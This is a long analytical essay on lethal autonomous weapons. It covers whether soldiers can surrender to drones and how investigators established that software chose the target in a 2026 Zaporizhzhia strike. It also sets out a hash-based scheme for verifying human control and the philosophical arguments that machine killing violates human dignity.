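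Sparrow considers several remedies. Requiring a human to approve each attack would work, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous and would be useless wherever jamming cut the link. Electronic "surrender beacons" might suit ships and tanks, but he finds it wildly implausible that every militia would issue them to its fighters. He prefers to confine these weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as attacks on submerged submarines.

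Sparrow also separates weapons by how long they operate alone. On a "tight leash", the weapon strikes soon after launch, at one of a few targets that someone is already watching. The person who launches it can first check that nobody is surrendering. If the enemy surrenders a moment after launch, the result is a tragedy but not a crime, just as it would be with an ordinary torpedo, which can run for up to forty minutes. On a "long leash", the weapon may search a wide area for hours or months, and no human has looked at the target it hits. One objection is that the attacker owes reasonable precautions to the particular person attacked, and an estimate that the weapon will rarely attack people who are surrendering does not meet that obligation. Another is that using such a weapon resembles ordering that there be no survivors. Sparrow does not settle the matter and describes himself as "conflicted".

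*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, rejects much of this. It points out that the law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so attackers do not have to guess at intentions. Machines can recognise someone laying down a rifle and raising their hands, and manufacturers have built this capability into some autonomous weapons.

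Events have largely favoured Sparrow's critics on the question of perception. He expected recognising surrender to stay difficult for perhaps several decades, partly because computer vision was poor in 2015, but it has improved enormously since. The problem of pretence remains, since a feigned surrender looks exactly like a real one. Even though a machine can recognise raised hands, a cheap drone built in a hurry to hit whatever resembles a target may not carry the software to do so.

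If better software made some autonomous weapons stop attacking people who surrendered, surrendering would be safer. But a target could no longer treat a drone turning away from raised hands as good evidence of a human operator.

### Who was controlling the machines that took prisoners

Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to uncrewed machines several times, and news reports often describe them as surrendering to robots. The best-documented early case was in Kharkiv region in July 2025. According to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*, an FPV drone hit a Russian dugout, and a ground robot then drove up and detonated three anti-tank mines. As a second robot approached, two survivors put out a piece of cardboard that read "We want to surrender". The Ukrainians saw it through a drone's camera, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground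 Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that aerial drones then guided the two men to Ukrainian lines. People were flying and driving these machines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that the brigade credited its drone and ground-robot operators.

In January 2026, three Russians were reportedly captured after taking off their gear and lying down beside a Droid TW-7.62, an armed ground vehicle. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the vehicle autonomous, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated. Both reports rely on the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in making its product seem advanced. Neither offers evidence that software decided to hold fire, so remote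 operation is the safer assumption.

In July 2026, near Pokrovsk, three Russians obeyed a drone with a loudspeaker and followed it to Ukrainian positions. The drone had a pilot, whose comments appear in 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026). In the largest case, that autumn, Ukraine said it captured more than 250 soldiers in an operation that used robots dropped behind Russian lines, as Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*. The robots were remote-controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026).

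In every one of these cases where it is clear how the machine was controlled, a person was controlling it. The cases show that someone can surrender to a machine when a human is watching through it, but they provide no example of a weapon that selected its own targets and accepted a surrender. They are also skewed towards successful surrenders, because the information comes from Ukrainian forces and a Ukrainian manufacturer, who have good reason to publicise surrenders that worked and little reason to publicise attempts that their operators missed or ignored.

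### Mercy for someone who has not surrendered

An attacker must accept a clear surrender, but may also spare an enemy who has not offered to surrender and could lawfully be killed. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collects soldiers' accounts of doing so. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a man ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, had a bathing German in his sights and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. Walzer does not claim that these enemies had a right to be spared. The soldiers who held back no longer saw the man in front of them as an enemy, but as someone much like themselves.

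The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, makes this kind of restraint part of his case against fully autonomous weapons. He argues that at present an attack must be lawful, and a human must also think it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove that human judgment. If their makers set them to use all the force the law permits, they will kill people whom a soldier would have spared. He gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American B-17 bomber in December 1943. Stigler could have won a medal for shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety.

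Software could copy some of this restraint, for example by ignoring people who are bathing or half dressed. But Orwell was unwilling to fire because of something he had not anticipated, and a weapon that follows its instructions has no equivalent of that reluctance. Soldiers may not feel it often, though. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that human compassion is dependable enough to matter much. Graves did not shoot the bather himself, but he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man.

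High-altitude bombing is a harder test of Heyns's argument. The crew can't see anyone on the ground, so nobody there can plead with them by waving a flag or looking ridiculous. Stigler flew close enough to see the wounded men inside the B-17, but that aircraft was returning from bombing Bremen, where people had no way to appeal to its crew. If killing people who have no chance to plead wrongs them, then bombers and long-range artillery have been used to wrong people in this way for a century, under full human control. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a similar point about the law, which does not require pilots or artillerymen to recognise wounded enemies the way an infantryman in the same trench could.

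A plea is possible when a human can see the person and still has time to stop. A bomber crew directly overhead may not meet either condition, although the pilot of a small drone with a good camera may meet both from miles away. A defender of Heyns can reply that the bomber crew might still refuse the mission, or turn back because they have lost faith in the war. But a commander can also refuse to launch an autonomous weapon, and neither decision depends on what the people below are doing.

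The argument from mercy therefore distinguishes AI-directed strikes from human-directed ones at close range, but not in general. When an autonomous drone replaces a piloted one that would have hovered over a soldier's trench, the soldier loses a chance of mercy he might have had. He also loses the chance to surrender if the autonomous drone lacks the software to recognise surrender. Premise 2 fails in his case, even if he cannot tell the two drones apart.

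Heyns concedes that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he values their hope that they might. Because hope depends on what people believe, someone who cannot tell whether a drone has a pilot can hope equally in either case, though the hope is in vain if there is no pilot. If autonomous drones became common, soldiers would have less reason to hope when attacked by any drone. Some might stop trying to surrender and be killed by drone pilots who would have accepted their surrender.

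### When a target could tell

A person under attack has the best chance of telling that a human is controlling the weapon when it is slow and close and responds to what they do. After the men in the dugout wrote a sentence, the attack stopped and a drone came to lead them out, so they had good reason to conclude that somebody had read their message. Even this kind of evidence is getting weaker, since software can now read a handwritten sign and reply aloud.

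Establishing that no human is involved is much harder. A drone that ignores a white flag may have a pilot who is cruel or never noticed the flag. A drone with no radio signal may be controlled through a cable too thin to see. Even if a soldier could rule out both a radio link and a cable, and saw the drone swerve to follow a truck that had only just arrived, an operator might have marked that truck seconds earlier, before the link failed.

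Premise 1 therefore holds for nearly everyone hit from high altitude and for most people hit by drones. In almost all the exceptions, the person under attack can discover that a human is there, rather than that no human is.

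## What investigators can establish after a strike

Investigators have far more time than a person under attack, and they can open up the weapon. Because they are outsiders with unusually good access, their findings matter most to premise 4, that the law should not rest on differences outsiders cannot see.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about fourteen kilometres from the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a gas station there. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

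*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, gives the Ukrainian account from military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and that its onboard software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

### Radio silence and missing antennas

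The drone was flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officials say that none of them gave off any radio traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. An ordinary Molniya has a pilot and a radio link. The silence of the whole group suggests that the Russians built or configured the drones not to transmit, whereas a single silent drone might just have had a broken transmitter.

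A drone that emitted no radio signal may have been controlled through a fibre-optic cable or sent to a preset destination, rather than directed by AI. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic version of the Molniya drone in July.

Wreckage offers limited evidence of how a drone was controlled. Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas. An explosion can destroy an antenna, so its absence from one burnt wreck means very little. But Ukrainian officials say some of the AI-guided drones Russia has been testing failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If an intact drone has no antenna, nobody was flying it by radio, and investigators can also open it to check for a reel of control cable.

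If a drone has a camera but no antenna or cable, nobody can see the camera's pictures during the flight. The camera must then serve the drone's own computer or make a recording that someone hopes to recover. The lack of a link rules out a remote pilot, but a person could still have picked the aim point on a map before launch.

### The computer and its contents

Investigators found that the drones contained the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It is powerful enough to analyse live video from a camera. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the computer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

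An Nvidia module in a drone is weaker proof of how any particular strike was directed, because a drone that carries one may have a human pilot. In June 2025 Ukrainians recovered a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, with the same module. Litnarovych (2025) reports in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* that it also had a radio modem through which Russian operators could steer it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away.

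DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) makes a similar point, that a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there. It also argues that the missing antennas and the computer are stronger evidence together, but it overstates the case by claiming that a drone that merely flew to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. Such a drone could use one to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. The same article describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that used its Jetson to navigate by stored images in those conditions, as Geran drones can.

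The contents of the computer are much more informative. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read it. They found terrain images for this kind of navigation. The images can help show where somebody sent the drone, but they would look the same whether a person or the software chose the final target.

The officials also say they found code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the only evidence that bears directly on who or what chose the target, because a drone that only had to reach a point on a map would not need a list of things to attack.

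A drone's target-recognition code may only have steered it, on final approach, to a target that a pilot had marked. If the drone had no antenna, though, a pilot had no link through which to mark a target. A missing antenna proves little by itself, but together with the code it makes a strong case that software chose the target.

Code shows what a drone could do, but an operator might have switched the recognition off for a particular flight. The best evidence would be a log of what the computer recognised, when, and how the drone steered in response. Meduza's list of the investigators' reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous includes no such log. The word "likely" in "most likely propane tanks" also suggests that investigators inferred the exact target. They could test part of that inference by running the recovered software on pictures of the gas station and recording what it picked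 out. They could also add people to the pictures to see whether it reacted to them.

Patterns of attack are weak evidence of whether a person or software chose the targets. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones hit the city's gas stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. Drones with software trained to recognize fuel pumps and tanks would produce this pattern, but so would an order to attack gas stations, which don't move and appear on any map.

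### Which wreckage, and who examined it

Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to present the strike as autonomous. Doing so makes Russia look reckless and puts pressure on Western companies whose parts are often found in Russian weapons. These motives don't make the officials' account false, and commanders who must defend a city from these drones also need to know how they work.

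Outsiders have checked some of the evidence. The officials showed debris from two AI-guided drones to New York Times reporters, who photographed the computer modules and sent the pictures to Nvidia. The company confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. This independent confirmation covers only the hardware, the least informative part of the evidence about the computer, because Nvidia could not tell from a photograph what software the module had been running.

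Meduza points out that the Times article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Accounts also differ on where the readable computer came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack". Tom's Hardware says investigators could read modules both from that attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Because the group had about six drones, a module from the attack could have come from a drone other than the fatal one. The fatal drone very probably ran the same software as the others in the group, but this is an inference from one drone to another.

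An independent examiner could settle much of this by copying the modules' memory and publishing the results. One private firm that investigates weapons, Conflict Armament Research, has examined AI-enhanced Russian drones that came down in Ukraine, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

Future investigators may recover less data. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, told Euromaidan Press that an AI-equipped Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit that would blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. The evidence about the gas station exists largely because the Russians left a computer unlocked, and they could easily encrypt future ones.

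### How much the software chose

If the Ukrainian account is right, as seems likely, AI directed the strike. But "guided entirely by AI" is an exaggeration, because people had already narrowed the choice of target to a single gas station. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The evidence of how the human and the software each contributed to choosing the target was on the same small computer.

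The software was steering toward something at the gas station and failed to get around a building. It had not chosen any of the three people who died. A drone flying to preset coordinates with equally poor steering could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. A human pilot watching the video might or might not have avoided the building. Investigators can conclude that software probably selected the target, but that the deaths resulted from bad navigation. Nothing selected Bubynets, which matters to anyone who believes that being selected by a machine wrongs a person.

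People on the ground could hardly have worked any of this out as the drone came down, but seven weeks later outsiders had a good case that software had chosen the target. Premise 4 is therefore weaker than it looks from the victims' position, at least when a drone survives in readable condition.

### Libya and Bakhmut

In March 2021 a panel of experts that monitors the United Nations arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from the area around Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

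The panel did not claim that an autonomous weapon had killed people, although news reports soon presented the attack as possibly the first time one had. It did not identify anyone the Kargu-2 had killed, and its sentence about programming could describe either what the weapon can do or what it did that day. It also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the troops, which could suggest a remote operator. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

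The panel was investigating who was sending weapons to Libya, so it did not need to determine whether a person or the Kargu-2's software chose the targets. The weapon's presence in Libya breached the embargo either way. Establishing what chose the targets requires the kind of evidence that Ukrainians found in Zaporizhzhia, such as readable software or recordings of radio traffic during the attack. Without it, investigators can establish little more than that a weapon with an autonomous mode was in Libya.

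The same uncertainty applies to better-known drones such as Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, which both have autonomous functions. A human normally supervises their missions, but the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller write in *Beyond the Ban* that it is unclear whether either side has ever used these drones fully autonomously.

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer told New Scientist about a battlefield test two years earlier near the city of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the manufacturer's team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The manufacturer says that nobody had any connection to the drones or could see their video. Futurism reports that the result was confirmed afterwards by flying a human-piloted drone over the area.

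The later flight could confirm that people were dead and things were burning where the drones had gone, but not whether software or a person had chosen the targets, because two soldiers killed by a piloted drone would look the same from above. The claim that software chose them rests on the manufacturer's description of how it launched the drones. Small Wars Journal introduces its assessment with "if true", and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) likewise treats the story as the manufacturer's claim.

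There are reasons to believe the company's claim that its drones killed without supervision. The company was there, and few people would invent such an admission. But it sells drones, and some armies want ones that can do this, so it also had a commercial reason to make the claim. A sceptic would ask for the software the drones were running that day, the launch records and the footage from the later flight.

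If the manufacturer is right that nobody could see any video, its own team did not know what the drones were attacking during the strike. The team knew beforehand that software would choose the targets, but even as the attacker it had to investigate afterwards to find out what the software had probably chosen.

In the two Ukrainian cases, the source of evidence also depended on who fired. Ukraine could examine the Molniya because it fell on Ukrainian territory, while whatever remained of the quadcopters near Bakhmut fell among Russian soldiers. A country at war can usually take apart its enemy's weapons and describe its own, so the public gets forensic evidence about the enemy's weapons and testimony about the country's own.

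### When the evidence is on the attacker's computers

If software influenced the decision to strike long before the weapon was fired, opening the weapon won't reveal it. On an October night in 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. About three hundred metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer called Barakat home from an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

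Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept with Airwars, that most of the Americans' surveillance was focused on the compound and that human observers missed the vehicle. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in images and video, detected it. The ground commander then called in the attack.

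This strike was human-directed, since a commander decided to attack. Barakat could see helicopters, and if he assumed that people had decided to fire on him, he was right. He could not know that those people might never have noticed the vehicle without software. He could not have learned this from missile fragments, because the same missile would have hit the vehicle in the same way if a soldier had spotted it through binoculars. Maven's part in the strike became public only years later.

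The American military reviewed and rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Even full disclosure would leave open what the software did wrong, if anything. Knowing that AI was involved at Barisha explains very little about why two men died. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat the men inside it as enemies. The commander may have made that mistake alone, or the way the system presented its detection may have encouraged it. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the commander saw on the screen or heard over the radio, and how long the commander had to think about it.

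Barisha is unusual because people outside the military know about Maven's role. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars has compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there, but Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes The Intercept as calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

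The American war with Iran in 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. A deadly strike on a school in Minab led to questions about the Pentagon's use of AI to find targets (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). AI helped American forces strike a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

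A pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, makes it plausible that some approvals were hasty, but it doesn't show that the approval of any particular target was. If one officer had approved them all in that time, the approvals would have meant very little. But many officers can work at once, and planners may have chosen a lot of the targets weeks or months earlier.

The use of AI in the campaign does not show that AI chose the school. Software might have suggested the building, an analyst might have relied on an old map that showed something else there, or a missile meant for another building might have gone astray. Investigators on the ground could test the last possibility by comparing the points of impact, since several accurate hits on one building are unlikely to result from a guidance error. They could not distinguish between the first two without records of how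 the building got onto a target list, and the attacker holds those records, even if it has a duty to investigate.

### Building the proof in beforehand

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to make such records trustworthy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They imagine a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Inspectors could not enforce it by examining the weapons, because a software switch might be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous, and Gubrud and Altmann think it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They propose instead that governments prove, after a suspicious attack, that a human had been in control.

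The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. One common type of hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so nobody can realistically produce a doctored file with the same hash as the original. A government can therefore give inspectors the hash, keep the file secret, and later prove that it has not altered the file.

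An attack under the scheme would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator and the responsible commander use physical keys that carry their identity codes. Without the keys the weapon does not work.
2. The operator selects a target and orders the attack. The control console saves the moments up to and including that order. The saved record contains what was on the operator's screen, the commands, the identity codes, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The government keeps it.
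3. A sealed device on the console stores the record's hash and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design is open for anyone to inspect.
4. The console's glass box sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which stores them and also notes when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation visit from time to time. They check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times into an archive.
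6. If somebody later suspects that a strike was autonomous, the organisation asks the government for its record, calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the archive.

Investigators can also compare the two times, because an order given after the weapon fired cannot have caused the shot. If they find the console's hash in the weapon's box, they also know that the two were in contact. Someone who stole the archive would learn nothing useful, because a hash alone does not reveal the data it was made from.

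Gubrud and Altmann describe all this as initial thinking, and it has weaknesses. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the console saved it, but not that the original record was genuine. An army could film an operator pretending to pick targets while software actually picked them. They also concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person issued a command.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because the record would reveal how well the weapon's cameras see and how its crews work. The paper therefore suggests that governments disclose only selected details, but inspectors cannot check an extract against a single hash of the whole record. The standard cryptographic solution is to hash the record in small pieces and combine the results, so that inspectors can check each piece separately. No technique can force a government to hand over anything, and a refusal would give inspectors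 grounds for suspicion but no proof.

The scheme suits weapons that return after a strike. A Molniya explodes on impact, which would normally destroy a glass box on board. Inspectors would still have the box on the console, which could show that someone had given an order, but not that this drone had carried it out. The drone could radio a last confirmation before impact, but jamming may block that too, and drones that choose their own targets are most useful where there is jamming.

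An army could also install different software after the inspectors left. An autonomous attack would then leave no valid record. The missing record would expose it only if somebody knew about the attack and could trace it to a weapon on the inspectors' register. That would require witnesses and wreckage, so forensic work like that in Zaporizhzhia would still be necessary.

Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. Russia's recent tests partly support this. The tests began in May 2026, and by early July Beskrestnov had publicly described a Molniya drone with a camera, a computer and no control antenna. But he found out because Russia was testing the drones on Ukraine. A government that used its own firing range to test a cheap drone, with a computer worth a few hundred dollars, would have a much better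 chance of keeping it secret.

Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal would be useful for cases like Barisha, although the main concern at the time was weapons that fire by themselves. They want the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if the system does not provide it. They also want the record to include what the operator was looking at. If the console at Barisha had kept such a record, an inquiry could have established whether Maven's detection was on the screen and how long anyone spent considering it.

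Governments might accept some of this out of self-interest. If its officers made the choice, a government could use the records to refute an accusation that software did. At present it can only deny the accusation.

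## Whether being chosen by a machine wrongs the person killed

Suppose an investigator proves that software selected a soldier whom a drone then killed. He was a lawful target, and a human pilot would have killed him at the same moment in the same way. Anyone who thinks the attackers still wronged him has to name a right they violated, and he had no right to be left alone by the enemy. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that in war the right to life amounts to a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. People who raise the dignity objection think that killing someone on a machine's decision violates a right of this kind.

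"Dignity" in this debate usually means the worth that people have because they are human. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an "essentially open concept", which allows even fierce adversaries to agree on the word. Koch, in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, explains that opponents of these weapons find it attractive because a ban based on dignity does not lapse when the technology improves. But this openness also makes it easy to claim that a weapon violates dignity without explaining how. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting this begs the question.

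The explanations that people do offer are quite different from one another, and a good reply to one may leave another untouched.

### Nobody weighed his life

Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro give a version that is close to law:

1. An attacker may take a life only if a person has judged that taking it is warranted in that case.
2. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody makes that judgement about the person it kills.
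3. So the killing is arbitrary, even if the weapon hits a lawful target.

The first premise comes from Asaro, who argues that nobody can delegate a power they do not have, and that no soldier has the power to kill without applying their mind. Heyns supports it by comparing autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think such a penalty violates the right to life, because the legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge considers the particular prisoner. People who program or launch an autonomous weapon also decide in advance what will count as a target.

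In Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by its answers. Heyns imagines a similar test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to say which ones a machine directed. He says a machine whose results matched or beat those of humans would be targeting properly, but he would still oppose letting it decide. He takes the same view of courts, where he thinks people would still see justice as something only humans can dispense, even if lawyers could not distinguish a computer's rulings from a judge's.

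The best reply is that soldiers have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A machine-gunner may fire along a fixed line at night, and an artillery crew may shell a map square. Engineers who lay a mine do not know who will step on it, or when. The law permits much of this, and Heyns acknowledges that commanders may target people by category, such as members of the enemy's forces, without identifying anyone. If the first premise requires somebody to consider each person who dies, it rules out most of the killing in modern war. If it requires only that somebody consider the attack, then a commander who sends an autonomous drone against a known enemy position may satisfy it.

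Heyns prefers the weaker requirement, that humans deliberate somewhere in the process but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". He therefore accepts weapons under "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much human judgement must govern a use of force. On this reading, his argument counts heavily against a drone that searches a province for a week, but hardly at all against one that a commander launches at a trench two minutes away. The objection is then to commanders knowing too little about what they are attacking, and it also applies to some artillery.

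In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) disputes the claim that killing by machine is arbitrary. He argues that a machine that reliably reaches the same conclusions as human experts on the law must be responding to the legally relevant facts, and that a process that does so is not arbitrary. Heyns replies to a similar point that consistency is not a virtue in itself, since genocide can be consistent. That is true, but a machine that commits genocide does not reach the conclusions of experts on the law, so the reply does not refute Zając's argument. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say what a person would consider beyond the law, and the obvious answer is mercy. Zając thinks the loss of mercy is the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections, but that it is too weak to justify a ban.

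He allows that the way a machine decides could matter for other reasons. A machine might commit fewer war crimes than the average soldier and still be capable of something a decent soldier would never do, such as deliberately shooting a toddler. That risk to toddlers would be a serious reason not to use the machine, but it wouldn't show that the machine wrongs the soldiers it kills lawfully.

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, replaces the first premise with a standard of conduct. He proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and keeps incidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, whatever happens inside it.

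Kahn imagines an officer who must capture a position but has only one company of soldiers, and expects them to kill civilians. The officer also has machines that could take the position while telling civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks respect for dignity permits the officer to send the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would prevent atrocities. In 2022 he believed that machines could tell civilians from fighters better than good soldiers in few situations, if any, so his conclusion depends on how capable machines become.

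His example is convincing about the civilians, who would surely choose the machines, but less so about the soldiers defending the position. Apart from necessity, Kahn's conditions all protect non-combatants, so a machine can meet his standard even if no one has asked whether a lawful target has a complaint about who or what selected him.

### A person treated as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013) compare autonomous weapons to mousetraps. A trap may be good enough for a mouse, but people owe one another more than that. Their argument draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a human being merely as a thing:

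1. Killing someone in a way that treats them as a mere object violates their dignity.
2. Programming a machine to select and kill people treats them as mere objects.
3. So programming a machine to do this violates the dignity of those it kills.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes a similar argument by the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen, who says these weapons treat people as "disposable inanimate objects" and deny the equality of persons, because the people who use them escape the physical risk that their targets face. The point about risk fairly describes much remote warfare, but it applies equally to a drone pilot a thousand miles away, so it does not distinguish AI-directed strikes from human-directed ones.

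Opponents often express the second premise by saying that the machine reduces its target to a data point. In one sense every modern weapon does this. A pilot looking through a thermal camera sees a few pale pixels, and an artillery officer receives a set of coordinates. If the phrase describes a real difference between human and machine, it must be that the pilot understands that the pixels are a man, while the software has no understanding of what a man is.

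Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, examined this kind of argument in a 2018 post on an ICRC blog. If people have dignity because they can make their own choices, she argues, then any weapon that kills them destroys what gives them dignity, whether it is an autonomous missile or one with a human operator. She also considers an older idea, revived by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that dignity is a high rank once reserved for nobles and now shared by everyone. On this account, a person might suffer an indignity if killed by something of lower rank, such as a machine. But then bacteria and wild animals would also violate the dignity of the people they kill, which Pop finds implausible.

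Pop's second point weakens the argument less than it seems to. A bear that kills a hiker does not insult him, but a guard who sets dogs on a prisoner may well insult the prisoner in addition to hurting him, and any insult comes from the guard. The most defensible version of the argument is therefore about the people who send the machine. The software's failure to understand what a person is matters only because they knew about it and sent the machine anyway.

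Anti-personnel mines are the weapons most like mousetraps, since they kill whoever sets them off. Many people find them repugnant and many countries have banned them, but the bans are poor evidence that killing a soldier with a mine insults him. Mines go on killing farmers and children for decades after a war, which is reason enough to ban them.

If dignity also depends on how a person dies, being killed by a machine may sometimes be more dignified. Koch observes that imprecise weapons have left many wounded people to die slowly and in great misery, and asks whether more precise weapons that kill at once might be an improvement. They might, but the improvement would come from their precision, and weapons operated by humans can also be precise.

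### Respect between enemies

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, again grants that autonomous weapons may come to identify lawful targets well in some settings. He then looks for what might still be wrong with them, and finds it in Thomas Nagel's 1972 article *War and Massacre*. Nagel argued that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons, and direct their hostility at them as such. Sparrow's argument is roughly this:

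1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect only if it expresses a relation between persons, one who decides to kill and one who dies.
2. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, there is no person on the deciding side.
3. So killing with an autonomous weapon fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty, which is that the second premise treats the robot as the killer when it may be only a tool. The relation would then hold between the officer who launches the weapon and the people it kills. The officer does not know who those people are, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who it will kill either. When a soldier lays a mine, it is not even settled who the victim will be. If an attacker can respect people while using these weapons, it is hard to see why using an autonomous one would prevent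 that respect. Sparrow adds that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about mines and missiles.

Sparrow also notices a tension in the defence. The more its supporters praise an autonomous weapon for making complex decisions by itself, the less it resembles a tool that carries out its user's intention. At the extreme there might be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine's choice came between any human decision and the result. If no commander can answer for a death, it is hard to believe any commander acknowledged the dead man's humanity. But Sparrow accepts that some of these weapons have no agency and simply transmit the intention of whoever uses them. This describes a cheap drone that flies at whatever resembles a tank better than it describes a system that plans its own campaign.

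Sparrow's remaining argument is based on custom. Societies differ on what counts as mistreating a corpse, but once a society regards some treatment as degrading, inflicting it expresses disrespect. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats them like vermin. If so, the officer who sends the robot does have a relation of contempt with the person it kills.

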